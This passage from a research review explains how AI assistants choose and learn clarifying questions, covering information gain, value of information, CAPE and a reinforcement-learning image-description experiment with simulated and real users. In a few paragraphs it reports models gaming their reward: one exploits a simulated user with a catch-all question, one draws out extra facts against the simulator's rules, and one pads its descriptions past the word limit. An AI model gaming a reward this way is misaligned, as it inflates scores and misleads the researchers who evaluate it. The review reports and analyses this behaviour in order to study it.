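5. It asks the user the question with the highest score.
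6. It adds the reply to the request as a new requirement.

The researchers suspected that models are better at producing solutions than at thinking of questions that distinguish between them, perhaps because their training text contains few clarifying questions. The method therefore has the model produce solutions and uses arithmetic to compare them.

The score is the *information gain*, or how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. If pₖ is the share of sampled outputs that lead to answer k, then

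information gain = − Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

The unit is the bit, and gaining one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The formula treats all sampled outputs as equally likely and assumes each leads to one definite, truthful answer.

If eight laptops are equally likely to be the right one for a buyer, identifying it takes 3 bits of information, since 8 = 2³. If four have large screens and four have small ones, a question about screen size leaves four laptops, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so it gains 1 bit. If only one has a touchscreen, asking whether the buyer wants one usually rules out only that laptop. The answer is no with probability 7/8, which leaves seven laptops (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits), and yes with probability 1/8, which leaves no uncertainty. The expected uncertainty afterwards is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the gain is about 0.54 bits.

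Three questions that each halve the remaining laptops are always enough to identify the right one. Ruling out one laptop at a time takes one to seven questions, about 4.4 on average.

Questions with more possible answers can provide more information. For the search function, the system could ask what should happen when the item is missing. Each of the four programs handles that case differently, so the reply provides 2 bits and identifies the program the user wants. If only information gain mattered, the best question would list every sampled output and ask which one is right, but the user would then have to examine them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with few answers that still divide the outputs evenly.

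Some questions have no clear answer even for a system that knows which output is right. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) subtracts this remaining uncertainty from a question's score. The paper illustrates this with invented numbers for a game of guessing a famous person. Asking whether the person is European scores 0.97 bits for the split, minus 0.17 for unclear cases, which leaves 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 bits for the split, but the model can only guess the answer for most of the candidates, including Barack Obama. Subtracting 0.88 for this uncertainty leaves 0.01 bits.

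### Calculated questions against plain prompting

Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested their method on a guessing game. A simulated user had one of 15 animals in mind, and the model asked ten yes-or-no questions. Before each question, the model sampled 20 animals and wrote five candidate questions. To measure progress, the researchers had the model list ten animals from most to least likely. The model scored 10 points if the right animal was at the top of the list, fewer if it was lower, and none if it was missing.

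| Score after ten questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes one question and asks it | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Model writes five and picks one | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Information gain picks from five | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |

Choosing the question by calculation gave the best results with all three models, although GPT-4o-mini did nearly as well when it picked from its own five questions. Llama did worse when it picked a question than when it asked the first one it wrote.

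Choudhury and colleagues report a larger effect in their version of the game. Across several models and types of target, their method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting and never lowered it.

The second experiment by Kobalczyk and colleagues is closer to ordinary work. The model had to write programs from short descriptions, and its questions were test cases. In the true-or-false form, it proposed an input and an output, and the user confirmed or rejected the pair. In the open form, it proposed only an input, and the user supplied the output. A correct program was used in place of the user, so the answers contained no mistakes. The system could also run its sampled programs on each test case instead of having a model predict their outputs.

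The table shows how many of the model's programs passed hidden tests after four questions, on 47 problems from APPS, a collection of competition-level programming tasks.

| Model | No questions | True or false, prompted | True or false, calculated | Open, prompted | Open, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 9% | 18.5% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | about 32% | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
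| Llama 3 70B | about 38% | 60.1% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 36% | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

The researchers conclude that the advantage of calculation shrinks as models become more capable, but their results support this only on HumanEval, the easier set of problems. There, calculation raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with open questions only from 83.5% to 83.8%. On APPS, GPT-4o-mini gained about 12 points with either form of question, more than any other model. A well-chosen question may help more on difficult tasks, even when the model is capable.

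Asking questions raised accuracy more than the method of choosing them did. Four prompted open questions roughly doubled GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, from about 36% to 75.1%, and choosing questions by calculation added another 12 points. Not all of this improvement comes from learning what the user wanted. The system discarded any program that failed a test case the user had answered, which removes ordinary bugs as well as misreadings. The prompted version also wrote only one question each time, and the researchers did not test letting the model pick from five, which had worked well for GPT-4o-mini in the animal game.

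### What an answer is worth

Information gain counts every reduction in uncertainty equally, whether or not it affects the result. *Value of information* is how much better the final output is expected to be because a question was answered. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, build a system around this formula:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

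Here θ is one possible version of what the user wants, b(θ) is its current probability, and U(θ, a) is how good output a would be for that user. V(b) is the expected quality of the best output the system could give now. The second line gives the expected improvement from asking question q. For each possible answer y, the system updates the probabilities to b_y and finds the best output again. It averages the expected quality of these outputs over the answers and subtracts V(b), the value of acting without asking. The system then subtracts a fixed amount for the user's effort and asks the best question only if the result is positive.

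In the laptop example, suppose the seller has two suitable machines, both grey. Laptop A has a strong graphics chip and laptop B is lighter. The daughter is equally likely to need 3D modelling or only drawing, and equally likely to prefer black or silver.

| Quality of the recommendation | Laptop A | Laptop B |
|---|---|---|
| She needs 3D modelling | 10 | 2 |
| She only draws | 6 | 9 |

If the system asks nothing, it should recommend A, which averages 8 against 5.5 for B. If it asks about modelling, it can recommend A after a yes and B after a no, which raises the average by 1.5 points to 9.5. A question about colour also splits the possibilities evenly and gains 1 bit, but A is the best recommendation whether she says black or silver, so the average stays at 8. If half a point is subtracted for each question, the one about modelling is still worth asking, while the one about colour lowers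 the score.

Choosing questions by calculation predates large language models. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) trained a small neural network on about 77,000 posts from technical help forums to rank clarifying questions by the expected usefulness of their answers. For example, if someone has trouble with settings on the Ubuntu operating system, it is useful to ask which version they have, but not what make their wifi card is.

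An answer can also be valuable because it gives permission. The calculation in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes a record of what the user has authorised. For example, an assistant may be certain which files the user means but still need permission to delete them.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a system, one that scored questions by value of information and one that scored them by information gain. Both versions used the same prompts, tracked what the user might mean in the same way, and subtracted a penalty for long messages. Both had to answer ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A simulated user knew which reading was right.

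With Llama 3.1 8B and the highest limits on message length, the value-based version asked 5.6 questions on average and scored 0.553 out of 1 for correctness, while the version based on information gain asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that chose questions only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the value-based version but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Using value mainly helps by stopping the system from asking about things that don't matter.

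How the value-based system compares with prompting depends on the model. A prompted agent running on the small Llama model asked 3.8 questions and scored 0.541. With a similar number of questions, the value-based system scored almost the same, 0.544, but used more than six times as many tokens. Prompted agents running on GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and were less accurate than the value-based system. They asked even fewer when the researchers gave them more room to reason, so extra reasoning did not replace the calculation.

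With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers beat all the systems that asked questions, because it listed the actors from several versions of the film. This can work because asking which reading the user meant has little value of information when one answer covers every reading. However, the scoring didn't penalise long answers, and a list of eight laptops would be less welcome than a list of four actors.

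The researchers also tested the value-based system on simulated household tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When it could ask questions but had no information about other users, it satisfied about half of the preferences. When its prompt included examples of what other users had wanted, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained for the task.

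### Learning from other people's preferences

CAPE, a system by Bose and colleagues, makes far more use of such information. It learns in advance which preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so the system can use an answer about one to help predict the other without asking.

CAPE is trained on complete profiles of simulated users, which contain ratings from 1 to 5 for features of an answer such as its tone and level of detail. For each feature, CAPE fits a small regression that predicts a user's rating from whichever of that user's other ratings are known. CAPE has about 12,000 parameters in total, compared with eight billion in the language models that the researchers tested against it.

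After each reply, the system updates its predictions for everything it hasn't asked. The researchers also built a version that sorts users into types, which makes the update easier to follow:

P(type | all answers) ∝ P(new answer | type) × P(type | earlier answers)

Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal. A casual user rates conversational tone 5 with probability 0.6, and a formal user does so with probability 0.1. If a new user answers 5, the probability that they are casual rises from 0.5 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. If half of casual users and a tenth of formal ones like humour, the same answer also raises the chance that this user likes humour from 30% to about 44%, without a question about humour.

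The regression version predicted preferences better, so the researchers used it for their main results. It either chooses the next question by information gain or asks about the most uncertain feature, whichever worked better in earlier trials for that kind of task.

In the experiment, each system asked a simulated user five questions, and GPT-4.1 then wrote an answer to suit the resulting profile. A score of 0 means the answer suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it suited them as well as one written from their complete profile.

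| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average user's profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE did best throughout, but its five questions added only four to six points over giving everyone what the average user wants (third row), which scored 72 to 82 points without asking any questions. The prompted model was a small Llama model with no data on other users, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would choose questions.

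In reinforcement learning, a model tries many sequences of questions and receives a reward based on the final answer. Bose and colleagues argue that one reward at the end can't show which of five questions helped. CAPE avoids this problem by learning from a separate rating for every feature.

### How often an answer changes the next question

A system that asks the same next question whatever the user says is using a fixed list, even if a language model writes the questions. Bose and colleagues measured this by counting how often two users received different follow-up questions after their answers differed for the first time.

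| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 17.3% | 29.1% | 28.7% | 22.4% |
| CollabLLM | 28.3% | 44.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 21.4% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 21.6% |
| CAPE | 49.2% | 39.4% | 61.8% | 43.3% |

In mathematics, reinforcement learning had produced a fixed list of questions. Similarly, on one medical task, eight users with different preferences all got the same first three questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and preventing errors. Only one of the eight had a listed preference that matched any of these topics.

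Changing the question often does not guarantee success either. In mathematics, CollabLLM, a model trained to be generally helpful in conversation, changed its questions more often than CAPE, but its answers scored only 26.4. It tended to move between generic topics, such as the user's background and how they liked to learn.

The fixed list in mathematics scored 76.2, the best result for reinforcement learning in any of the four fields and only 3.9 points behind CAPE. Users' preferences overlapped more in mathematics and medicine than in the other two fields, which favours asking everyone the same questions.

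CAPE provides the strongest evidence against elaborate question selection. When the researchers had it pick questions at random but still update its predictions after each reply, its answers scored within 0.01 of the best selection method, on a scale from 1 to 5, in all four fields. In a separate comparison, five selected questions worked about as well as six random ones. Nearly all the benefit came from what the system inferred from the replies. The researchers did not test a fixed list with the same inference, but random selection also ignores the replies when choosing questions, so a sensible list would probably do about as well.

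### What a fixed list offers in return

A fixed list takes almost no computation. Kobalczyk and colleagues count on the order of 125 model calls to choose one of five questions using 20 sampled outputs if a model also has to supply the answers, though their prompts combine many of these calls. They expect the number of calls to matter less as models become cheaper. The delay may matter more, since the user waits for every question. CAPE is an exception because its regressions are very small.

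Fixed lists are also predictable. Users can see how long the form is, answer in any order and go back, which some participants in the image study had asked for. Every user answers the same questions, so a company can compare replies and notice when one question confuses people. Someone can also check each question for jargon, loaded wording and requests for private information before any user sees it, which matters most where a bad question could do harm, as in medicine.

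A fixed list can't skip questions that an earlier reply has made irrelevant. How many unnecessary questions this adds depends on how the questions relate to each other. If eight laptops differ in screen size, weight and price, with two levels of each, three fixed questions identify the right one as quickly as three calculated ones. But suppose the first question is what the laptop is for, each of its two possible replies leads to a different second question, and each reply to those leads to a different third. Any one buyer still needs only three questions to tell the eight outcomes apart, but a list that works for everyone must contain all seven (one, then two, then four), and four of them will be irrelevant to any particular buyer.

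CAPE's users resembled this second case, because each cared about only two to four of the 15 features the system could ask about. A fixed list of five would miss many of the features that mattered to them. However, the system infers many of the missing preferences from other answers, which may be why random questions did so well.

A designer can partly combine the two approaches. CAPE chooses from a set of features that exists before the conversation starts, so a team could write and test one question for each feature and let the calculation decide only the order. The seven questions in the branching example could also go into an ordinary form that shows only the relevant ones. Both designs let the team check the questions in advance, but neither can cover a topic the team didn't think of.

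For a shop that regularly sells laptops, a tested set of questions asked in a calculated order seems the better choice. The shop can learn from past customers which preferences go together, and its stock limits which questions are worth asking. Questions written on the spot make more sense for one-off requests, such as writing an unusual program, because nobody could have prepared a list for them.

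### When the sample or the probabilities are wrong

The calculation can compare only the outputs that the model sampled. Suppose all eight sampled laptops are Macs, but the architecture course uses a program that runs only on Windows. A question about the operating system would score zero because the answer is the same for all eight, and the score would not show that Windows laptops were missing from the sample. The system would then ask about screen size instead.

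Asking the model for variety helps a little. Kobalczyk and colleagues told the model to produce a "diverse, and representative" set of animals and measured how well the sample could distinguish good questions from poor ones. With ten animals, the instruction raised the average information score from 0.46 to 0.57. With 30 animals, it raised the score only from 0.58 to 0.60, so a larger sample has much the same effect as the instruction. Choudhury and colleagues found that models concentrate on a few possibilities even with careful prompting and settings that encourage variety. An open question at the start, or a "something else" option with room to type, is a simple safeguard because it lets the user name what the sample lacks.

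Models also suggest outputs that earlier replies have ruled out. Choudhury and colleagues saw this regularly even with GPT-4o, and more often as the conversation grew longer. They therefore check every candidate against every earlier reply and discard those that don't fit. But if a user answers wrongly, this check can permanently exclude the right output, as happened with the cabinet-finding robot when some of the yes-or-no answers it received were wrong. To reduce this risk, they discard a candidate only if the user would be very unlikely to give that reply if the candidate were right.

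Using the model's own probabilities can also lead to worse questions. In the animal game, Kobalczyk and colleagues tried weighting the sampled animals by those probabilities instead of counting them equally. This lowered the score after ten questions from 6.2 to 4.1 with GPT-3.5 and from 6.3 to 3.9 with Llama 3 70B. Both models scored higher than this when they asked the first question they generated. Equal weighting is crude because it treats a rare wish as being as likely as a common one, but here it did less harm than favouring the animals the model rated most likely.

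Value of information depends even more on good probabilities, because it also uses them to decide whether to ask at all. Dong and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis. They then varied the penalty for each question in a test that combined the two tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. At low and moderate penalties, their method beat the best of the alternatives they had tuned, for instance by 5.01 to 3.65. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while a system that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate estimates, their method would also have asked nothing, so it presumably overestimated how much the answers would help.

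Looking only one question ahead can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose laptop A scores 6 points and laptop B scores 2, unless the buyer both uses a certain program and works on very large files, in which case the scores are reversed. Each condition independently has an even chance of being true. Recommending A without asking averages 5 points. Asking about either condition alone still averages 5, because a yes only makes the two laptops equally good on average. Asking about both raises the average to 6. A system that judges each question by itself would therefore ask neither, while one that uses information gain would favour asking both. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks only one step ahead.

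Unlike the baseline, CAPE deliberately assumes preferences that the user never discussed. These assumptions are right often enough to raise the average score, but a user with unusual tastes may get an answer shaped by what similar people want. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a preference is inferred and letting them correct it. They also warn that the learned patterns could carry social biases.

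Real users may also answer carelessly, and most of these systems have been tested only with simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the effect of careless answers by having the simulated user brush off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." Their system did not account for such replies, but it remained the most accurate when it had to commit to one answer. When they raised the share of brush-offs further, both calculated versions largely kept their accuracy, while the prompted agents became noticeably less accurate. The test did not include users who confidently give a wrong answer. Such answers would mislead the calculation more, because the system can at least recognize that a brush-off contains no information.

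## Training a model to ask: the image description experiment

Calculating the value of each question takes many model calls while the user waits. Training a model in advance to ask useful questions avoids this calculation. Ordinary training doesn't help much, because the people who rate a model's replies usually see one reply at a time, and a complete answer tends to look better than a question. Several research groups have therefore judged questions by what happens after the user replies.

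In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had a model question simulated users, then trained it on the conversations that made an ideal answer most likely. GPT-4 had written the ideal answers with full knowledge of each user. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated people who meant different things by the same factual question. Favouring the clarifying question that led to the right answer for the most people raised accuracy by about five points out of 100. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

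Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a more direct measure. They hide some details of a complete image description and count how many the model recovers by asking. The count serves as a reward for tasks like this one, which have no single correct answer because many different images could contain the same details.

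### A request with known gaps

The descriptions come from DOCCI, a collection of photographs that people have described at length. A language model splits each description into single facts, then writes a yes-or-no check for each fact and assigns it an importance weight between 0 and 1. The researchers started with 2,000 descriptions and kept the 479 that yielded at least 20 facts. They used 290 for training, 111 for choosing between versions of the trained model, and 78 for the final test.

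For each description, the program hides between 1 and 15 details, picking important ones more often. The language model then writes a short request from what is left. In one test example, the request asks for a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details:

| Hidden detail | Importance |
|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 |
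| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 |
| The sign has a black outline | 0.7 |
| The sky behind it is blue | 0.7 |
| The light pole extends to the left | 0.7 |
| The sign is weathered | 0.6 |
| The two birds sit apart | 0.6 |
| There is a tree | 0.5 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite simulates the user, with instructions to answer only what the assistant asks, in one or two short sentences. If a question covers several things, it answers only the most relevant one. If a question is too general, it replies "Ask me about one specific thing." If the description doesn't cover what the assistant asks about, the simulated user states no preference.

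After the last question, the assistant writes a complete description of the image. Another call to Gemini acts as a judge and applies the check for each hidden detail to this text. The reward is

recovered share = hidden details that the new description states / all hidden details

A description that mentions the horse and buggy, their direction, the outline and the blue sky covers four of eight details and earns 0.5. If the details were weighted by importance, it would earn 3.0/5.4, or about 0.56. The researchers trained with the unweighted score. The two scores were almost perfectly correlated and ranked all the test conditions in the same order.

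The judge reads only text, so training doesn't require generating images. The researchers generated images separately to check that better descriptions also led to closer pictures.

### Asking, deciding and composing

The assistant is Qwen3-8B, an open-weights model with eight billion parameters. It has three roles, each with its own prompt:

- In the *ask* role, it writes one short question about whatever would matter most to the user and is still unclear.
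- In the *decide* role, it answers yes or no to whether it should ask another question.
- In the *compose* role, it writes the final description in 100 to 180 words. It must keep everything the user stated and fill important gaps with the most likely choice.

All three roles share the same weights, so training one can harm the others. When Andukuri and colleagues trained their model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. They fixed this by also training it on its own answers. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model learned to state things about users that it had never asked about.

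Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to ask questions and compose the description, but not to decide whether to ask. In each training conversation, the model had to ask one question per hidden detail unless the simulated user stopped first. Because it couldn't avoid asking, every attempt provided evidence about which questions work. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) shows how training can fail without such a signal. It gave agents that use software tools a small bonus for recovering a missing value, but the bonus added something to the ordinary task reward in only 1.9% of the groups of attempts, too rarely to teach the behaviour.

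### How questions earn credit

Each training step uses eight requests, and the model holds 32 conversations about each. All 32 start from the same request with the same details missing, so the program can compare their rewards directly. It subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward.

Suppose four conversations about the road sign recover two, four, four and six of the eight details. Their rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.5, so their adjusted scores are −0.25, 0, 0 and +0.25. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the last conversation and less likely to write what it wrote in the first.

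The subtraction also removes most of the credit for easy guesses. A model might write "blue sky" for any outdoor scene in daylight. If it does so in all 32 conversations, each reward and the average rise by the same amount, so the adjusted scores don't change.

Although the reward comes only at the end, it covers the value of every question. Let R(h) be the share of hidden details that the best possible description would recover after conversation h, and let h₀ be the request alone. The value of a question is the increase in R that its answer brings. For three questions,

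[R(h₁) − R(h₀)] + [R(h₂) − R(h₁)] + [R(h₃) − R(h₂)] = R(h₃) − R(h₀)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the final recovery minus R(h₀), the recovery from the request alone. No question can change R(h₀), so maximising the final recovery also maximises the total value of the questions, as the value-of-information formula defines it. This assumes that the model writes nearly the best description its information allows.

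Rewarding the total also gives credit to questions that help only later, which a system that looks just one question ahead can miss. Asking whether the sign has a picture may recover none of the eight details, but it leads to a question about what the picture shows, which may recover two, and the final reward credits both questions.

The drawback, as Bose and colleagues pointed out, is that a single score can't show which questions helped. In this experiment, the score applies to everything the model wrote in a conversation, including its private reasoning. Training on many conversations reduces the problem, because a useless question will also turn up in unsuccessful ones. The experiment used roughly 150,000 conversations.

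Other researchers reward each question separately. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score for assistants that handle shop orders and flight bookings. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers but hasn't said how to pay. Asking for the payment method scored 0.65, while asking the customer to confirm the exchange again scored −0.05. It is unclear whether rewarding each question separately would also have helped with the image descriptions.

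### Recovery with simulated users

Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version of the assistant with a patient user who answered every question, and another with an impatient user who could stop at any point and answered about two thirds of the questions on average. The table shows the average share of hidden details recovered in the 78 test cases. The rounded figures are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

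| Condition | Untrained | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Model decides when to stop, patient user | about 12% | about 70% | about 63% |
| Model decides when to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

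With a patient user, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. The first row shows that this improvement came from asking questions. Without them, the model trained with the patient user recovered 13.6%, about the same as before training, so it had not become better at guessing. Questions added about 13 points for the untrained model and about 65 for the trained one.

The model trained with the impatient user did guess slightly more, recovering 18.2% without questions. Its descriptions were also about 130 words longer than the untrained model's, despite the prompt's 180-word limit. The reward probably encouraged this, because it doesn't penalise a description for adding things the user never wanted, and a longer description is more likely to mention a hidden detail by luck. The other trained model's descriptions were hardly longer than before, so its result is more convincing.

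The researchers expected a model trained with an impatient user to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But with impatient users, it recovered less than the model trained with a patient user. They chose the patient-user model for the study with real people.

A high score could also mean that the model was exploiting the simulated user. Deng and colleagues saw this in early experiments, where the simulated user revealed another part of its goal whenever the model asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The model soon asked little else, so they switched to a stricter simulated user that answers such questions with "No, that's all."

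The instructions in the image experiment guard against the same trick, and the researchers checked how well they worked. Answers to the model trained with the patient user contained 1.06 hidden details on average, and only 1% of those details were volunteered. But 31% of the answers revealed two or more, although the instructions allowed only one. The model had asked about the general topic for 81% of the details and about the specific property for only 18%. It seems to have learned to ask questions just specific enough to get an answer but broad enough to bring out more than one fact. That is a sensible way to question a person too, but 78.2% is probably higher than it would be if the simulated user had followed its instructions exactly.

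The questions also became much longer. When the number of questions was fixed, training added 22 to 37 words to the average question and 7 to 10 words to the average answer, even though the prompt still called for a short question.

### Stopping too early

In the last two rows of the table, the model decides when to stop and may ask up to twice as many questions as there are hidden details. The untrained model recovered no more than it did without asking, because it rarely asked. Both trained models asked far more often but still stopped too soon. Their recovery was 7 to 13 points lower than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail.

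The test cases had about 8.6 hidden details on average. When tested with the patient user, the model trained with that user stopped after about 6.7 questions, and the model trained with the impatient user stopped after about 3.8. After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, the difference in how well the two models recovered hidden details was no longer significant. The model trained with the impatient user therefore recovered less because it asked fewer questions, not because it asked worse ones.

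This is unsurprising because deciding was the one role that training left out. The models' greater willingness to ask must have carried over from the other two roles. Training the decision directly would be an obvious next step, but it would need a penalty for each question. Under the present reward an extra question can only help, so the model would learn to ask as many as it is allowed.

Even so, the model trained with the impatient user recovered about 63% of the details with fewer than half as many questions as details. Someone who dislikes questions may prefer that to 76% after eight or nine questions.

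### The study with 76 people

The researchers then tested the untrained model and the model trained with the patient user on people recruited through Prolific. They had registered their plan in advance but relaxed its time threshold for exclusion by five minutes, which affected three participants. Of the 79 people, 76 remained. Each completed six rounds, for a total of 456.

In each round, a participant saw a photograph and tried to get an image generator to reproduce it. They wrote a prompt, then answered up to 15 questions one at a time, and could stop whenever they liked. The program generated a single image at the end. Each person had three rounds with each model, in random order. Participants were told that a bonus depended on how closely their images matched the photographs, but everyone received it.

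The researchers measured closeness with a model that turns texts and images into lists of numbers and compares the lists' directions. A similarity of 1 means two lists point the same way. The reported gain is the final result's similarity to the target minus that of the participant's first prompt, or of an image made from it.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
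| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, final description to reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, final image to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Tokens generated by the assistant | 5,563 | 2,698 |

With the trained model, people answered about two fewer questions and finished about a minute and a half sooner, and their images were closer to the photograph. However, each exchange was more work. A question and its answer averaged about 95 words, compared with about 40 for the untrained model.

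People saved time by answering fewer questions. Each question took about 46 seconds, and once the researchers adjusted for the number answered, the two models differed by 2 seconds per round, far less than the margin of error. The trained model also generated less than half as much text as the untrained one, mostly because it reasoned less before each question, so people probably waited less for it. If so, they spent more time reading and typing per question with the trained model.

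The researchers suggest that participants stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough after a few good questions. Participants may also have grown tired of long questions that called for long answers. The researchers didn't ask them how demanding or useful they found the questions, so the study can't separate these explanations. The better images favour the first one, but participants could have given useful answers and still grown tired.

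The gains in similarity are small, and it is hard to know whether anyone would notice a difference of less than 0.01 between two images. Adjusting for the number of questions and for the photograph raises the trained model's advantage for images to 0.014. But the model itself affected how many questions people answered, so the unadjusted difference, which is still statistically significant, is safer to rely on. The trained model had no significant advantage when people answered no questions or only one, which again suggests that the advantage came from the questions.

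With both models, however, the final descriptions scored lower than the participants' first prompts on similarity to the photograph itself. The drop was smaller with the trained model. The researchers suspect that this measure is sensitive to the length and style of the text.

People also had less to gain from the questions than the simulated users did. They wrote their first prompts with the photograph in front of them, at a median length of 74 words, whereas the simulated requests left out up to 15 details. People still left out enough for questions to help. The photograph also made the questions easier to answer, because anyone unsure about the background could look at it. Someone who wants a logo or a dream interior has no such reference and may not know the answer until they see a few options.

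### Compared only with its untrained self

The untrained Qwen3-8B was a weak baseline. In the study it asked one participant "What time of day is it during daylight?" and often asked yes-or-no questions about minor points. The researchers didn't test a stronger model with a good prompt, or any of the methods that choose questions by calculation. They show that training can greatly improve a small model, which matters to anyone who wants to run one cheaply, but not that a trained small model asks better questions than the best models of late 2026 without special training.

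A fixed list of questions would have been another useful comparison. After training, the model often asked what to include in the background, the foreground, the composition or the visual style. One participant was asked "What should be included in the depiction of the elephant sculpture", which depends on the request, but many of the other questions would suit almost any picture. A form with four or five of these general questions might have worked nearly as well. Bose and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a fixed list of questions in mathematics, and something similar may have begun to happen here.

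Participants could also have spent the same time expanding their own prompts. A round with the trained model took more than seven minutes, including the time to write the first prompt. The study doesn't show whether looking at the photograph again and writing another 50 words would have brought the image as close.

Wu and colleagues also tested their original model with a prompt telling it to ask for clarification. With real people, CollabLLM took 15.6% less time than this prompted version, and one participant complained that the prompted version kept asking the same questions. This suggests training can do more than a simple instruction. But the original model was an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a larger one may follow such an instruction better.

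### What simulated users can teach

Training on this scale would be impractical with real people, so the method depends on how closely a simulated user resembles a real one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One simulated user was a model instructed to play a user, as in the image experiment. Another was a model trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

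Training with the role-playing model made no measurable difference. People preferred the resulting assistant to the original 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user in 58% of comparisons with the original and 57% of comparisons with the role-play-trained one. Using a larger model for the role-playing didn't help either. The researchers think role-playing models are too predictable and cooperative, so an assistant never practises with the confusing or impatient replies that people give.

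Role-playing may have worked for the image descriptions partly because of the reward. Pranav M R and colleagues counted specific facts, while Suh and colleagues had language models rate whole conversations. The task may matter too. In automated tests by Suh and colleagues, the realistic user had its largest advantage in creative writing and no significant advantage in mathematics or programming, where there is usually a right answer. Reproducing a photograph is closer to mathematics or programming, because a person looking at the photograph and a model reading its description will give much the same answer to a question about the sky. The success with images is therefore weak evidence for tasks like planning a holiday, where people may misstate their wishes or change their minds.

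Role-playing can sometimes work for writing too. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM that way, and people rated it higher on the same three kinds of document. The two studies used different models, rewards and ratings, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

The choice of simulated user also affects the test scores. Andukuri and colleagues got 72% when they tested with the same role-playing model as in training, but their best results with two other models in that role were 65% and 62%. Pranav M R and colleagues also used the same simulated user and judge for training and testing, so their study with people is better evidence than the 78.2%.

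Simulated users are even less suitable for judging whether a conversation was pleasant or worthwhile. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found that the simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback. More capable models did not generally simulate users more realistically. Counting recovered details avoids this problem but does not measure how the user feels about being questioned.

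The study with people also showed how to improve the simulated user. In training, the impatient user's willingness to answer was set at random before the conversation began, so it didn't depend on what the assistant asked. But real people answered more questions from the worse assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people keep answering while something important is missing and stop once they feel they have said enough. A simulated user could imitate this because it has the full description and can check which details have not come up.

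## Whether models notice what is missing

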